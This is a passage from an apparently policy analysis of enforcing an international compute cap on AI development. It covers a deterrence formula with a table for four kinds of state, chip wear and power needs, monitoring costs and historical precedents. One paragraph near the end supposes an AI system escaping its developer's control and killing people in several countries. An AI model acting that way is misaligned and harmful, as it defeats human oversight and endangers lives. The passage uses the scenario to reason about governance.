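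Chips also wear out. A state that hides plutonium can wait for inspectors to lose interest, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Suppose a state under a complete embargo has 1,000 chips, and a fifth of those remaining fail each year. After five years it would have about 330, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take nearly three months instead of one.

Better algorithms can cancel this gain. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a cluster that shrinks by a fifth can do 2.4 times as much as it could the year before. Wear therefore helps the coalition hold a state below a fixed number of operations, but it will hold the state below a fixed level of AI ability only if algorithms become less than 25% more efficient each year.

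Finally, large clusters need a lot of electricity. Centrifuge plants use little by comparison, which is one reason states have been able to hide them. A frontier project at 140 megawatts would normally need a grid connection that outsiders could find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, so there may be exceptions. Only a few governments have such reactors, and they are mostly nuclear powers.

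All three advantages depend on frontier AI continuing to need many specialised chips in one place. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say the same about mutual threats of sabotage, which they expect to stay stable only while rivals can see and reach each other's projects.

### Estimates for the four kinds of state

A government complies when (d × f − w) × L is greater than G, where L is the loss from the penalty and G is the gain from refusing, both as percentages of the target's annual economic output. The table applies this to the four kinds of non-cooperating state. Each cell gives a working value and then a range. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities, and other people could reasonably choose different values.

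| State and demand | d | f | w | L | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state: no secret cluster of 1,000 chips | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) | 0.1 (0.05 to 0.15) | 6 (4 to 8) | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.8) | Complies, 1.08 against 0.5 |
| Transit country: no large rentals to restricted customers | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) | 0.7 (0.3 to 0.9) | 0.1 (0.05 to 0.2) | 2 (1.5 to 4) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) | Complies, 0.78 against 0.4 |
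| Supplier country: no chipmaking machines for outsiders | 0.9 (0.8 to 0.95) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.4) | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.1) | 3 (2 to 5) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | Refuses, 0.26 against 0.5 |
| Nuclear power with its own chips: no frontier project | 0.9 (0.8 to 0.95) | 0.1 (0.02 to 0.2) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.3) | 8 (4 to 15) | 20 (5 to 50) | Refuses, −0.48 against 20 |

Some of the numbers have a rough basis. For the small state, L ranges from the average total cost of failed sanctions to that of successful ones, based on the figures in the section on sanctions. For the supplier country, G is lower than ASML's 2024 sales to China, which were a little under 1 percent of Dutch output, because sales are not all profit. The values of f follow the rough judgements in the last section. For the nuclear power, w is high because its leaders know what happened to Iran. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United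 States left the 2015 deal in 2018 and brought back sanctions, and that IAEA reports confirmed Iran was still complying afterwards.

One can find which quantity decides each result by moving each quantity to the end of its range while holding the others fixed.

For the small state, only d, the chance of detection, can reverse the result. The government refuses if it thinks d is below about 0.26, which is well inside the range for a 1,000-chip cluster. Doubling the penalty L to 12 lowers this threshold only to 0.20, and below 0.14 no penalty works, because the government then expects punishment just as often if it complies. The coalition would gain more from better import records than from heavier sanctions.

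The transit country's government complies as long as it thinks the coalition will follow through on its threats at least 43 percent of the time. A licence requirement already in force should keep that estimate above 43 percent, but a few conspicuous exemptions or another reversal in Washington could push it below.

The supplier country, by contrast, refuses because it doubts that coalition members would harm their own chip supply. It would give in only if f rose from 0.15 to about 0.24. That is a fairly small rise, so a narrow penalty that spares the coalition's own factories might be enough. Detection hardly matters, since it is difficult to sell a machine the size of a bus in secret.

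No single change within these ranges makes the nuclear power comply. Even if d, f, w and L all take the values most favourable to the coalition, the threat deters only gains worth less than 2.1 percent of output, and the lowest value of G in the table is 5. Threatening air strikes would raise L, but f would fall further because the coalition would be risking nuclear war. With the working values, the government would comply only if G fell below −0.48, meaning that it would prefer to hold back even if nobody threatened it. That could happen if it feared the technology and could see that its rivals were holding back too.

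These tests understate the uncertainty because several quantities can change at once. Weak evidence lowers both d and f, since allies hesitate to act on it. With the least favourable values of d and f and the highest value of w, the transit country refuses to comply regardless of what it stands to gain. The estimates for small states and transit countries are therefore fragile. The estimate for the nuclear power would hold under almost any reasonable change except one in G.

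### What it costs to watch the states outside

In past cases each state stood alone, but a coalition would face many at once. In a post defending the draft agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that even harmless non-members burden the coalition, because someone has to check that they are harmless.

Monitoring costs each member the most at the beginning, when the coalition is small. Suppose 50 countries have enough chips or data centres to need watching, and monitoring each non-member costs $10 million a year. With ten members and 40 outsiders, the total is $400 million, or $40 million per member if split equally. With 40 members and ten outsiders, it is $100 million, or $2.5 million per member. A country with an economy of $10 billion would pay 0.4 percent of its output to join early and a sixteenth of that to join late, so it has good reason to wait. The MIRI team also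 expects smaller countries to hesitate because they have less intelligence capacity. It suggests that wealthy founders pay for most of the early monitoring and help poorer members with the rest.

Money is probably a smaller problem than the chance that some outsider breaks the rules unnoticed. Suppose each outsider has only a 2 percent chance in any year of completing a banned run that nobody notices. With ten outsiders, the chance that at least one does so is 18 percent a year. With 40 it is 55 percent, so a coalition can deter each state fairly well and still fail in most years. ECOWAS has also faced several military governments at once, but it never had to search for them, because every coup was public.

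Members can also evade the rules through non-member countries. The MIRI team worries that a member might secretly move research to a country nobody monitors, and that even a few leading researchers who emigrated could make a small programme disproportionately capable. Its draft would forbid members' citizens from assisting banned research anywhere, but it would be hard to arrest those who had already left.

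The burden of enforcement depends largely on the level of the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that enforcement costs rise as the cap falls, because more states and companies become able to break the rule. They also find that if the coalition controls all new chips, it has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. That would no longer hold if chips were smuggled or if a non-member made and sold its own. If the coalition controlled both problems, the remaining stock outside it would shrink every year. A cap near the frontier would leave only a few outsiders worth watching closely, while the MIRI draft's limit would extend that scrutiny to any state that could buy 1,000 chips.

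### Whether so few cases support any inference

A handful of cases, all from other fields, can't support statistical conclusions about compute, and no one should use them to estimate f. ECOWAS intervened in two of the three disputes compared earlier. Even if those three had been a random sample of identical disputes, a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate of intervention would run from 9 to 99 percent. The cases are also famous, and some influenced others, so they are neither a random sample nor independent.

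*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that some of the scholars who draw on nuclear history raise the same worry, since there has been only one nuclear age. Hatz argues that comparisons can still be useful when the two fields differ, because they supply concepts such as deterrence, show which methods are unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. On this view, it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy wouldn't suit AI.

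That defence works better for warnings than for forecasts, but the comparison table supports a somewhat stronger argument. If enforcement failed in an easier case, we should expect it to fail in a harder one. ECOWAS did not enforce a rule whose violation was shown on television, against a state with no nuclear weapons and an army a ninth the size of Nigeria's. Forcing China to close a data centre would be harder on all three counts. The argument isn't conclusive, because ECOWAS controlled nothing as scarce as advanced chips, but that scarcity gives a coalition less leverage over a state that makes its own.

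The same reasoning can favour the coalition. CoCom slowed the Soviet Union's access to Western technology for decades, although it had to cover far more goods and suppliers than a chip coalition would. Denial should therefore work at least as well against a state that has no chip industry and no friendly producer. The success in The Gambia does not support a similar inference, because nearly every condition there was easier than it would be for a compute cap.

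### What a shared AI disaster would change

A serious AI disaster could make all the estimates obsolete. Leaders who had dismissed the danger might accept inspections, and voters might tolerate losses that now seem absurd. This objection has some historical support. Hatz describes how the atomic bomb led governments between 1944 and 1951 to consider plans that would normally have seemed naive, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work.

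The plan failed anyway. Hatz lists causes including growing hostility between the powers, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. One study in her review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown how terrible and how useful the weapon was, and within weeks Stalin had set up a special committee to build one. In the formula, the bombing lowered G for those who wanted to be rid of the weapon and raised it for a government that didn't have one.

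An AI disaster could split governments in the same way. If a system escaped its developer's control and killed people in several countries, each government might conclude that the technology threatens its owner. G could then turn negative even for a nuclear power, and in the worked example a value of −1 would be enough to reverse the result. If instead one state used AI to cripple another's army, governments would conclude that no state can safely go without it, and G would rise.

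A disaster would probably make follow-through more likely immediately, because frightened governments would accept larger losses. For the small state in the table, raising f to 0.9 and lowering G to 0.2 would cut the necessary chance of detection from 0.26 to about 0.15. The actual chance of detection would hardly change, because a 1,000-chip cluster would be no easier to see and new verification methods would still take years to build. If the disaster came from a model that others had already copied, a cap on training would come too late to contain that model.

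Baker's history suggests that a shock achieves more when an inspection system already exists. After the 1991 Gulf War, governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb despite IAEA inspections, and they greatly strengthened the agency's powers. In 1946 there was no such agency. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. A chip register with many gaps would do little to stop a determined state today, but governments frightened by a shock could extend it, and they might have only a few years to do so before old rivalries returned.
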